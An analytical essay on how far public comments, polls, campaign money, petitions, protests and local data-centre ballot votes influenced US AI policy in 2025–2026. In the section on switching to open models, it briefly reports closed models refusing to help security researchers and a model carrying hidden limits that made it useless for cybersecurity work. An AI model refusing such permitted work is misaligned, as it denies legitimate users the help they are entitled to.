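Officials probably pay little attention to most comments from individuals. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests about AI. They left out 10,452 attachments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much substance. They also removed copies sent by mass campaigns, which seem to have little influence on final rules.

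Businesses submitted more of the 2,664 remaining comments than any other group. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, while comments from individuals cited 38% fewer than those from businesses. This is some evidence against the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments, though companies can also lobby officials in private.

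An agency may cite a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies have a legal reason to show that they read the comments they reject, since a court may later ask whether they did.

The final Action Plan, published in July 2025, mostly reflected the private sector's concerns, according to *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026), which compared the plan's topics with those in the responses. Individuals had written more about AI's effects on their lives. According to IAPP's *AI in every home*, the plan went further on data centres than commenters had suggested, promising faster permits partly by weakening environmental rules.

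But covering similar topics doesn't prove that the companies' letters changed the plan. President Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025, before anyone had commented, to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The administration and the companies may have agreed from the start.

### Polls, letters and campaign money

Organised groups can make their own views look like a spontaneous public reaction. For example, advocates can commission a poll, which news sites may report as research. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) introduced the AI Policy Institute's June poll as "a new study", although the institute is an advocacy group.

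Letters have a similar problem. More than 200 companies signed one in defence of open weights, but a company's signature records a decision by its executives and doesn't show what its employees or customers think. This also applies to campaigns by organisations, although union members can at least vote out their leaders. More than 90 organisations, including trade unions and environmental groups, launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" in July 2025, according to AI Now Institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*.

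The largest sums have gone into elections through super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the major donors to the industry's main fund, Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

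The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to figures from The Intercept in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, but some of the advertising attacked his past work for the software company Palantir instead of his AI bill, so his loss is weak evidence of what voters thought of the bill.

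Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races, although its network had $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the funds' change of tactics to a backlash against AI in both parties.

AI super PACs lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency money together. These funds backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with results. They spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

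Public First, which had spent money to bring about the results, called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats did well across the country in November, so many of the Republicans would probably have lost anyway. The defeats show that money couldn't save these candidates, but they don't show that voters punished them for their views on AI.

### Petitions and protests

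The best-known petitions have called for tighter restrictions than any government has proposed. The open letter of March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. The first list of signatories included fake signatures, one of them in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping. No leading company paused. Elon Musk, one of the most prominent signatories, announced his own AI company less than four months later.

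In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the first letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that greatly surpasses humans until scientists broadly agree that such AI is safe and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The range of signatories suggests that worry about AI crosses political lines, but signing takes less than a minute, and no country has adopted the ban.

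Far fewer people have protested in person. About 60 joined a demonstration by the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, accusing the company of breaking its safety promises. That September, a few protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither company stopped developing frontier models. The hunger strikes don't indicate how many people share the protesters' views.

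### The federal ban on state AI laws

Opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws had more success. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

The government clearly changed its decision, but it is hard to say how much the public influenced the change. The attorneys general were defending their own powers. The ban lost a crucial supporter when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise because it didn't do enough to protect children and musicians. The state laws at stake covered things like fake videos and automated decisions, and few dealt with frontier models.

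The victory was also incomplete. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Senate bill drafted in September 2026 is another attempt to override them. This time Congress would offer federal safety rules in exchange, which may divide the opponents.

### The surge of September 2026

Attention to AI risk rose sharply after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

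The surge seems to have made people care more about AI without changing many of their opinions about it. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, according to Navigator Research, though the release of Claude Mythos and the fight over data centres also happened in that period. The share who think AI is moving too fast barely changed, perhaps because most already held that view.

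Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model, and the company had its own reasons to improve security. But the surge may have made the delay easier to justify to investors, because a company whose staff resign in protest has more reason to show that it is careful.

### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in American towns and counties decided whether to restrict data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

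Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of all voters on these measures rejected data-centre development. Citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures. In Ohio, the group Conserve Ohio supported restrictions in ten cities and villages, and Ruddock reports that all ten passed.

Places usually hold such a vote only when residents are already angry about a project or afraid of one, so the 77% is not an estimate of national opinion. But the votes had legal force and the margins were large, so they are better evidence of strong feeling than petitions are.

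People objected mostly to the local effects of data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity prices, land use and local control among voters' concerns. Mahoney quotes Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, who said that people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time" he knocked on a door. Others objected to air pollution and heavy water use, or to building in Black neighbourhoods that already had more than their share of industry. One campaigner in Texas told Ruddock that rural people resented billions in tax breaks for data centres while their schools were closing.

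None of these complaints is about a model helping someone make a bioweapon. Many voters would probably have opposed a factory that used as much water and electricity. The AI Policy Institute's wording experiment does suggest AI itself matters to some people, but the real ballots didn't offer data centres with safety standards as an alternative.

The votes may slow AI development slightly by making it harder to find sites for data centres, though a company that loses in one town can try the next. Statewide limits would have a larger effect. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on new data centres, according to Ruddock. But a pause would delay safe and dangerous uses of AI alike, and would not require anyone to test a model.

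### Switching to open models

People who distrust the companies or the government can also switch models. Before 2026, the evidence on how many did so was mixed. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (2025), its report with Andreessen Horowitz, found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. Chinese open models had grown from about 1% of traffic in late 2024 to almost 30% in some weeks.

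Large businesses, however, seemed to be moving away from open models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that open models' share of business use had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if closed models look dominant. But both findings could be true, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, while a large company may prefer one supplier with a support contract.

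Most of those who explained their choice cited cost and quality. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. The start-ups that opposed a ban on Chinese models in July 2026 feared losing access to the open models they already used, largely because the alternatives were more expensive.

After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, users had more reason to fear being cut off and to switch to open models. Security researchers also have reason to switch because closed models may refuse to help with their work, as Hugging Face found during its breach. One Hacker News user complained that Fable was useless for their field even though they belonged to a programme for cybersecurity users.

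It is hard to measure how many others did the same. When a company moves its daily work to a cheaper model to save money, the change shows up in traffic figures. But a company that fears a shutdown may keep using Claude and store an open model on its own servers as a backup, which outsiders wouldn't notice. Traffic figures therefore understate how many people are preparing for a cut-off. On the available evidence, most of the actual switching was to save money, and it is unknown how many back-up plans were made out of fear.

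### When companies and governments changed course

Small groups of critics won the fastest changes. One day after AI researchers protested, Anthropic agreed to make Fable 5's hidden limits visible. In October it promised to revise its draft bill after safety advocates criticised the leaked text. These few dozen critics achieved more than 100,000 signatories did, probably because they knew the subject, some were customers or allies, and they asked the company to give up little. Anthropic could reveal its limits without removing them, but it might have lost its lead by pausing.

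The White House did not ban Chinese models after the startups' letter, so the startups may also have helped to prevent a ban. But officials denied that they had seriously considered a blanket ban, and outsiders can't tell whether the letter changed their plans.

Elected officials have stronger reasons to respond to large numbers of people, especially if they vote. The towns that restricted data centres had little choice, because the ballot measures were binding. Americans have not yet voted on a ballot measure about whether the government should test frontier models before release, so Congress has only polls, letters and campaign donations to go by on that question.
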